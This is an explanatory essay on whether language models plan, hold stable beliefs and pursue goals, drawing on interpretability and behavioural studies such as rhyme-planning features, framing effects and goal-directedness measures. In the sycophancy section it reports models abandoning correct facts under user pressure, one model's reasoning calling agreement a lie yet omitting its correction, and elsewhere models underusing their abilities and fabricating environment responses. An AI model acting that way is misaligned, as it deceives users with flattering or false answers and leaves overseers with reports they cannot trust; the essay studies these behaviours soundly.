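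The claim about pretraining is true of each separate penalty but misleading about the weights. When a model processes "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the vectors at "carrot" help to predict the word after "carrot". Through attention, they also help to predict every later word. Backpropagation therefore passes the errors on those later words back to "carrot" too. In symbols, training moves the weights against the direction

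Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i,

where ℓ_j is the penalty at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i. A text with ten positions has ten terms in which i and j are the same, and 45 in which the penalty comes later than the computation. Training can therefore favour a computation that does nothing for the next token, provided that it helps with a later one. (In reinforcement learning the reward often depends on the whole reply.)

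### Two accounts of looking ahead

Probes can sometimes recover later tokens from an earlier vector. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In the pre-caching explanation, the model computes something because it will help predict later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. For example, keeping track of a story's topic would help predict nearly every word.

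Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by training "myopic" models, dropping the terms that link a computation to later penalties. A myopic model can still use its earlier vectors, but training doesn't adjust those vectors to help at later positions. If it predicts as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

The first test was an artificial task where preparation helps. The network received a list of random numbers, and at some positions it had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and add the results. A small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and store it for later. The ordinary network did this even when only one position in a hundred required the sum. Its error was at most 0.10, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic networks. Always answering zero would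 give an error of 1.26.

On ordinary text, by contrast, the myopic model did almost as well as the normal one. Using GPT-2's design, the average penalty was 3.40 for the myopic model and 3.28 for the normal one, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, which favours breadcrumbs. However, in another family of models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion weights, the advantage of ordinary training grew with size. Current assistants are far larger, so that trend probably matters more than the small gap in GPT-2.

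### The carrot and the rabbit

A model could prepare for later tokens in this way without choosing an ending and writing towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, chooses an ending in advance. They gave it the line about the carrot, which ends in "grab it", and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

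According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought until the end of the line, where it would pick a word that both rhymed and made sense. To test this, they built a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks out of 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

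The researchers then edited these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", the model tended to end the line with "green". Of the tokens they tried, this edit worked only at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like", the word that introduces "a starving rabbit". This is better evidence of planning than the rhyme itself, because if the model had chosen "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, "rabbit" could not have influenced the choice of "like".

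In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. With "green" added, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line about the peaceful night. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

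### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Other researchers have since looked for planning in models with public weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models, with 1 to 32 billion weights each. They altered a vector at the end of the first line to push the model towards another rhyme. One model had continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the edit changed the middle of the line as well as the end.

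In another test, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the earlier words of the line must have been leading towards it. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs even in models with only a billion weights.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found something more limited. They replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, up to 63 per cent of the new lines took the other rhyme. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models they tested, almost none did, although probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break there too. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line and apparently didn't use the rhyme information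 at the line break. Harding's second condition for representation requires use in order to exclude cases like this.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues could often change the rhyme by editing the vector at the last word of the first line, which is rather like changing that word. A model that attends to "wing" as it writes can favour words that lead towards that sound without having already selected "sing". This is a weaker form of planning than Haiku's, in which a particular word was active in advance.

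Under the strict definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to write it later and to write earlier words that fit it. In the paper's simplest example, "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" will follow. In a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "an", and switching them off made "an" less likely. In a similar task, some smaller models could do the arithmetic but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". When the Qwen3 models wrote couplets, they often identified a rhyme ahead of time but seldom chose the earlier words to fit it.

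Evidence that models plan at the scale of a story is weaker still. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and divided them into events, about twelve per story. Probes could predict the kind of event, such as a change in a relationship, at least four events ahead. But they clearly beat predictors that used only the text so far when predicting the next event, and not when predicting later ones. For those later events, the probes may pick up only what an attentive reader could guess.

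### Where training fails to teach planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task that is easy to describe but that next-token training fails to teach. Their version uses numbered points, but a road map works the same way. Five roads leave a depot, and each passes through several villages without crossing the others. The model receives a shuffled list of links between neighbouring villages and a destination at the end of one road, and has to write out the route. All five roads look alike at the depot, so the model can choose the first village only by tracing the road back from the destination.

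During training, though, the model always receives the correct route so far. To predict the third village, it only has to look up which village follows the second. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to look ahead only from its errors on the first village. Their models chose the right road about one time in five, no better than guessing, even after 200,000 examples. When the researchers reversed the routes, so that the model started at the destination, it learned the task easily.

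This is a real failure of next-token training, but a less general one than it first appeared. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked models for the first village only, which makes the shortcut useless. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four. GPT-4o and a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reached five steps with further training. GPT-5.4, a more recent OpenAI model that the researchers could not train, reached seven steps when they showed it some examples and switched off its written reasoning. (They counted any result reliably better than guessing.)

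Longer routes are hard to learn because training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If there were ten possible operations at each step, a three-step method would be one of 1,000 combinations and a six-step method one of a million. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, yet models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Saparov and others, in which small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. Transformers can therefore carry out longer plans than they discover by themselves. Ordinary text presumably contains both easy and hard problems too, but GPT-5.4 still managed only seven steps.

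### Plans in words and plans in vectors

All these limits apply to what a model computes without writing anything down. A transformer puts each token through the same number of layers, however hard the problem is. Maar and colleagues quote the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues, who argue that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own.

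Written reasoning gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. In a model with 96 layers, a result written down after one pass can go through another 96 layers in the next. On the road map, the model can write the villages in order from the destination back to the depot, which needs only one lookup per step. Xu and colleagues found that models trained to do this solved routes of twenty steps, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates. A written plan also stays in the text, so the model can use it hundreds of tokens later.

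A model can also reason without words between steps. In the method of *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), the model's output vector becomes its next input, in place of a token's embedding. This comes close to Hinton's 2015 idea of a network that reasons by moving from one thought vector to another. A vector might keep several choices open, where a token would record only one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) found this in small transformers that searched a network of points for a route. Each successive vector resembled all the points the search could have reached by then, especially the newest ones.

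It is less clear that ordinary language models can do the same. According to *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), pretraining biases models toward a single token. If researchers give such a model a blend of several tokens as its "thought" without retraining it, the model ends up representing only one of them.

### Why a planned line is not yet a goal

Haiku's choice of "rabbit" partly fits the definition of a goal, since it directs the words that come before it in the couplet. A goal should also lead a system to change its means when circumstances change. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model rhymed with "habit" instead, which looks like a small case of this. But "habit" was already active at the line break, so suppressing the stronger candidate may have been enough to produce it.

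The experiments with "green" suggest that the model wasn't committed to the rhyme. It wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme, whereas a poet who wanted a rhyme would probably reject the word. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were forcing the feature to stay active. A fairer test would leave the vectors alone and insert a few words halfway through the line so that "rabbit" no longer made sense. If the model then found a different rhyme after many kinds of interruption, it would be reasonable to say that it had the goal of rhyming, at least until the end of the line.

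Even then, the goal might belong to the text more than to the model. A model continuing a thriller may plan a kidnapper's threat several words ahead and choose each word to fit the ending, without having the goal of kidnapping anyone. To find out whether a model has goals outside the text, researchers have to give it a task in which its words have consequences and see what it does when its first attempt fails.

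## Do models act as if they had stable beliefs?

If the delivery model is fairly confident that the Mill Lane bridge is closed, that confidence should affect the probability it gives when asked, whether it sends a van on a long detour, and whether it would accept a bet on the closure. An interpretationist can test this without access to activation vectors by asking a model many differently worded questions about the same fact, estimating its confidence from some of the answers, and using that estimate to predict the rest.

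Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this test on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a profile of a patient from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease and needs screening.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, hidden werewolves eliminate the other players, who try to identify them. The model reads what one player knows partway through a game and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
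- **Social experiments.** The model reads the materials from two versions of a survey experiment and judges whether the first produced the higher average answer.

Each case came with sixteen prompts. One asked for a probability, two asked the model to pick one of five descriptions or ranges of probability, and thirteen asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts combined four thresholds with three wordings. For a threshold of one third, the first wording told the model to act if the probability was at least 33.3 per cent. The second offered a bet that gained 2 points if the event was real and lost 1 if it wasn't. The third said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm. All three wordings imply the same rule for anyone who maximises expected points. If the probability is p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above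 one third.

### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder assume that a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, represents the language model's confidence about each case. All sixteen answers depend on z and otherwise vary independently. Stated probabilities scatter around z, and the chance that the model acts rises with z. Without these restrictions the test would mean little, because a single number could encode any pattern of answers.

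For decisions with a stated threshold τ, one version of their formula is

logit P(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The slope β measures how sharply the choice depends on confidence, and the offset α is a general leaning towards or against acting.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6, the threshold is one third, the slope is 2 and there is no offset. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 for the confidence and 0.5 for the threshold, and their logarithms are 0.41 and −0.69. The gap is 1.10, which the slope doubles to 2.20. The probability of accepting the bet is then 1 / (1 + e^−2.20), or about 0.90, so a single refusal wouldn't show that the model lacked the belief. With a confidence of 0.2, it would accept only one time in five. With a steeper slope, the model would follow the threshold more closely.

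In the main analysis, each decision prompt had its own offset and slope, which Smolin and Wilder fitted on most of the cases and tested on held-out cases. They estimated z from the three answers about probability and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the strongest models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in answers. The weaker models scored much lower. Allowing a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions.

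Smolin and Wilder also ran a more demanding test, of whether the formula transfers. They fitted the formula with τ on two of the wordings and predicted decisions under the third, then did the same with the domains, and finally changed wording and domain together. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. A statistical fit to the quirks of particular prompts would not normally carry over from one domain to another, such as from kidney patients to werewolves. Predictions for the weaker models got considerably worse.

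The weaker models also applied different thresholds to equivalent prompts, often needing more confidence to accept a bet than to act on the same odds worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have something like degrees of confidence, but don't convert them into decisions using the rule in the prompt. In the strongest models, the differences largely disappeared, and the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

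A model that was consistently wrong about kidney disease would pass these tests, because they don't measure whether answers are true. The nine models included two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra, but none from Anthropic or Google's Gemini line. Smolin and Wilder dropped any case where one of the sixteen answers didn't follow the required format. This removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 and none for GPT-5.6 Terra, so some weaker models were scored only on the cases they handled best.

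### Confidence that changes during reasoning

Every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so a model might form its confidence while writing out its reasoning. To test this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 (the version with 12 billion weights) and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. They then sampled five probabilities from each piece.

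About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning it wrote before answering. Its answers might cluster around 0.2 after one piece of reasoning and around 0.4 after another. In a second experiment, answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted each other to some extent, so the weights and the facts of the case seem to determine part of the model's confidence, and the reasoning determines the rest. People may also reach a different view when they rethink a problem, but they usually remember their previous one.

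### When wording changes the choice

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this on models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In the gain wording of one scenario, a safe option saves 200 of 600 people for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the loss wording, 400 people die under the safe option. Across four such scenarios, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording.

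These older models answered without written reasoning, which seems to matter. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss, while reasoning models were not. They suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

Reasoning doesn't remove every such effect, though. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each pair of prompts gave the same odds in different words, such as a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding. The advice changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4 per cent of pairs overall, in 33 per cent for GPT-5 and in 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet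 4.6. It flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent of pairs. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", as one would expect if wording nudged a model across a vague boundary between a definite answer and an uncertain one.

The prompts in these studies state the probabilities, so a model can have the same beliefs about the outcomes under both wordings and still weigh them differently. The effects are therefore stronger evidence against stable desires than against stable beliefs. The same applies to *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), in which 82 models were given two logically equivalent descriptions of a group vote. They chose one of the options 4.3 per cent of the time under one description and 68.8 per cent under the other.

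*FramingQA* (2026) tests something closer to belief. It keeps the factual evidence fixed and changes whether the question assumes the correct answer or a wrong one. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact. If the delivery model answered that the bridge was closed when asked "Why is it closed?" and that it was open when asked "When did it reopen?", neither answer would help much in predicting where it would send the van.

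### Probabilities that don't add up

Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts all concern one event, so they can't show whether a model's probabilities for different events are consistent with each other. In one of their Werewolf games, a player faces six others, exactly two of whom are werewolves, so the probabilities that each is a werewolf should add up to 2. A model could be consistent about each suspect separately and still give probabilities that add up to 3.

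*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looked for inconsistencies of this kind. If a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, someone could sell it a bet on each at those prices. The model would pay 1.10 in total and get back 1, whichever outcome occurred. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and it is possible only if the probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

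When Filbry and colleagues asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers allowed a Dutch book more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. The models can evidently apply the rules when the conversation includes their earlier answers, but they don't seem to draw on one lasting set of probabilities across conversations. A model's beliefs may therefore be more stable within a conversation than between conversations.

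The coherence of a model's probabilities also depends on how researchers obtain them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checked whether the probabilities that Qwen3.8, a model with 27 billion weights, gave to a statement and its negation added up to 1. The sums were off by 0.293 on average when researchers read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, but by only 0.122 when the model stated them in words. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) derived coherent probabilities from models' internal vectors, which suggests that some of the incoherence arises when a model puts its estimate into words.

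Filbry and colleagues also tested how models change their probabilities as evidence comes in. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein, gave the model every relevant probability, and compared its conclusions with the exact answer from Bayes' rule, the formula used earlier for the two coins. The models diverged badly from that answer unless they reasoned in writing, in which case recent ones came close. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only when it could write and run code. This shows that models can calculate what a rational believer would conclude, but they may not be disposed to revise their own beliefs that way when nobody asks for a calculation.

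### Saying one thing and doing another

A model's stated probability could be consistent and still be unrelated to its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether they would diagnose it.

The main test used by Yamin and colleagues checks whether a model's decisions depend on information that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it more often in those who turn out to have it. Its diagnoses must then depend on something about the patients that isn't reflected in the 30 per cent. Every model they tested showed this pattern to some degree in all four medical settings. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, knowing the model's choice as well as its stated probability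 reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. They conclude that the stated beliefs of the strongest models are imperfect but useful summaries of what guides their decisions. They add that passing such tests is closer to "failing to falsify" a belief than to proving it, since a model that deceived people skilfully enough could also pass.

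Other mismatches are larger. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found that models' stated confidence often didn't match their actions, such as their bets on future events. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often report useful estimates of their own uncertainty but still answer when they could decline and a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty. In the choice formula, the confidence z may be reasonable while the offset α strongly favours answering. An interpretationist could then attribute a sensible belief and an odd preference to the model, provided the preference also predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

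Some recent evidence suggests that models can act as if they had stable beliefs. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models learned negative or positive beliefs about themselves while playing a single role, an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The beliefs persisted in other roles. In most sets of models, those trained to believe they were worthless were 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to believe they were worthy. One would expect a belief to spread to other behaviour in this way. But confidence, trust and giving up on hard problems changed with negative beliefs regardless of their content, and one measure changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

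### Giving in to the user

Models also change their answers when people disagree with them, a tendency known as sycophancy. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to play a user who was wrong and never gave way, for up to 25 turns. In one set of conversations, the user insisted on a false factual claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and in the other, on a stereotype. A conversation counted as a collapse if the model asserted the user's claim as its own view. The table gives the percentage of conversations that collapsed within 5 turns and within 25.

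| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

In between 2 and 8 per cent of the conversations counted in the figures for false facts, the model didn't state the correct fact to begin with. GPT-5.6 Terra is also one of the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study, so its answers can fit together very well across sixteen separate prompts and still change under sustained pressure.

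It can be reasonable to change one's mind when someone disagrees. *BASIL* (2025) separates sycophancy from reasonable revision by comparing a model's new probability with the one Bayes' rule would give from its own earlier estimates. For example, if a model is 80 per cent confident and learns that a user who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, its odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1.7, or 63 per cent confidence. A fall to 20 per cent would be too large, and the user repeating the same opinion should have little further effect. In Tang's experiment, the user had to offer a new argument each turn, so some loss of confidence could have been reasonable, but the facts were simple and the arguments were mostly fallacies.

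The models may have kept their original beliefs. In the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the correct answer still appeared in the reasoning in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply omitted it. This is consistent with a stable belief combined with a desire to please the user. A stronger test would be to ask the model, right after it gave in, to order parts for a new traffic light. If it ordered metal detectors, the collapse changed what it said but not what it believed.

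### What the objections assume

Smolin and Wilder's test covers only questions with two possible states, each asked and answered once. This limitation matters most to interpretationists and to dispositionalists such as Marcus, who would also want to see long tasks in which several beliefs combine. For Schwitzgebel, no set of prompts would be enough, because prompts don't test for experiences.

Dutch books and framing effects rule out beliefs in models only on a strict form of interpretationism, which requires believers to be nearly rational. That form would exclude people as well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people's probability judgements systematically break the rules of probability, and that GPT-4's broke them in similar ways. A looser form requires only that beliefs and desires predict behaviour well enough, and the strongest models Smolin and Wilder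 tested meet that standard within the three domains. They didn't give the sixteen prompts to people, so their study doesn't show how these models compare with human believers. Incoherence matters less to a representationalist, because a state inside the delivery model could represent the bridge as closed and cause the detour even if the model's stated probabilities added up to 1.1.

Representationalists instead object that good predictions may reflect a pattern in text rather than a belief. Medical writing links old age and high blood pressure with kidney disease, so a profile that mentions them could raise the answers to all sixteen prompts even if no single state in the model represents the patient's illness. A simple risk calculator would pass the kidney test if it computed one score from the profile and compared it with each threshold, but few people would say that the calculator believes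 the patient is ill.

An interpretationist can exclude the calculator for the same reason as the thermostat, and can add that a calculator can't play Werewolf. This reply is reasonable but won't satisfy a representationalist, who wants to know whether one internal state produces all sixteen answers. Researchers could test this by altering a candidate state while the model processes a patient's case and checking whether the stated probability, the bets and the screening decisions all shift together.

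## Do models pursue goals?

Even when the delivery model believes the Mill Lane bridge is closed, it takes the northern road only if it is also, in some sense, trying to get the parcel to its address. The wording studies already left the goal half of this explanation less well supported than the belief half. People also use the word "goal" for at least four things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

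### Four things called a goal

- A **training objective** is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as a reward for each parcel that arrives on time.
- A **prompted goal** is an outcome that someone states in the model's instructions, such as "Get this parcel to 12 Weir Street by noon".
- A **persistent goal** is an outcome that the model keeps working towards when circumstances change, by finding new means.
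- A **standing preference** is one that the model brings to every task, such as a preference for short answers or for agreeing with the user.

The training objective doesn't determine the others, because training rewards only what a model does in the cases it meets during training. Suppose developers reward the delivery model for delivering urgent parcels first, and all the urgent parcels in training, and only those, have red labels. A model that puts urgent parcels first and a model that puts red labels first earn the same reward, and neither needs to want the reward itself. They behave differently only later, when a customer sends urgent medicine in a plain white box. If the model then competently delivers red-labelled parcels first, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

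A model given a goal in a prompt may not keep pursuing it. It can accept the instruction about Weir Street, write out a sensible route, and then give up at the first fallen tree. It can also work hard at the task while having a standing preference, perhaps for finishing quickly, that favors different actions.

The blogger Kolen Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who defines wanting without reference to feelings. An AI system wants something if it shows "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Gowers thinks it practically certain that AI systems have wants in this sense. Cheung adds that a model trained with a reward wants the reward, because it is built to be very good at getting it. That conclusion doesn't follow from Gowers's definition. The red-label model got its reward throughout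 training, but its behaviour fits the aim of delivering red labels first at least as well as it fits the aim of getting the reward.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Gowers leaves open when it is reasonable to think of behaviour as fulfilling an aim. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's answer by measuring how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour if they assume it pursues a certain outcome than if they guess at random.

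Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right, with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose an outcome the mouse might be pursuing and give it a value, called its utility U. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
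2. Work out how a mouse with this aim would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else about it as possible.
3. Pick the level of competence that best predicts the real mouse, and compare the predictions with random guesses.

For a single decision, the second step gives

P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U(each possible action)).

This is the softmax function again, with utilities in place of a language model's scores. The number β measures competence. At 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the better option more and more reliably. The measure is then

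goal-directedness = average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1 / number of options)],

added up over all the decisions. For this mouse, the best predictions give the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. With ten such decisions the maximum is 6.9, because a longer record can provide more evidence of a goal.

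MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility, so counting the cheese as worth 2 instead of 1 changes nothing. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, so the delivery model's routes couldn't be directed at producing sunshine, however well they matched the weather. Oddly, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure picks up any reliable relation to the outcome. If researchers don't know a system's goal, they can search a set of possible outcomes for the one that best predicts its behavior. MacDermott and colleagues suggest doing this for content recommendation software that might be changing its users' tastes.

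The measure is less strict than Dennett's standard. It compares the assumption of a goal with random guessing, whereas Dennett asks whether talk of goals does better than a description of the mechanism. A thermostat that always switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it gets the maximum score for keeping the room at 19 degrees. A high score can show that behaviour is reliably related to an outcome, but an interpretationist would still have to compare the explanation in terms of a goal with simpler ones.

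The result also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. If the smell of cheese always comes from the cheese, a mouse that is after the smell scores the same as one that is after the food. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard find conceptual and technical problems with the definition and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. That conclusion is too strong for the mouse, because a researcher could put the smell and the cheese on opposite sides. Assuming one of the two goals would then predict the mouse's behaviour better than assuming the other, whoever was watching. Their argument is stronger for a language model, because nobody could list every outcome it might be pursuing, let alone separate them all.

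### Ability and effort

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time might be trying as hard as it can with a poor sense of smell. It might also have a perfect nose and not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the abilities it has for a goal it has been given:

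goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

The mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a mouse acting at random averages 0. If the mouse's nose is accurate only 80 per cent of the time, the highest average it can reach is 0.6, so it scores 1. If its nose is always accurate, the highest average it can reach is 1, so it scores 0.6.

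To apply this to language models, Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of toy blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the three, four or five blocks available. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was typically off by about 10 per cent. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of one block when that was its only task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated every block that accurately and stacked the two with the highest estimates. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's own 16.5, the model would score 0.75, because its towers gained 1.5 centimetres over random ones while the simulated towers gained 2.

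Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to carry out such a plan while the software replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Most of the eight models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking more.

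The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when instructed to "really go for it", though they still fell short of what its abilities allowed, and it built worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their replies short and finish promptly, and a model with that preference would take too few measurements. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always trade off an explicit goal against others, such as saving energy. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's responses, so the results describe an older kind of assistant.

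### An agent on a grid

Neither measure uses information from inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls, moving one square at a time, and its prompt contained the whole map as text.

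On average, 97 per cent of the model's moves were the best available on seven-by-seven grids and 79 per cent on fifteen-by-fifteen ones. On open grids of all sizes, every move was a best move, but in the most maze-like grids only two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring moves in a particular direction.

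The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run, so it could pursue one thing as a means to another. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected the key about two thirds of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent on matching grids without a key, but that is a difference of only about four runs in roughly a hundred pairs.

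Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in games. If so, it had a small standing preference for keys that interfered with the prompted goal. In the grid with the door, nobody could have told this preference from the goal, because fetching the key served both.

To find out why the model made mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from a few of the model's activation vectors. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. On average, they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids, but they recovered the walls poorly. An average of 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been right if the reconstructed grid had been the real one.

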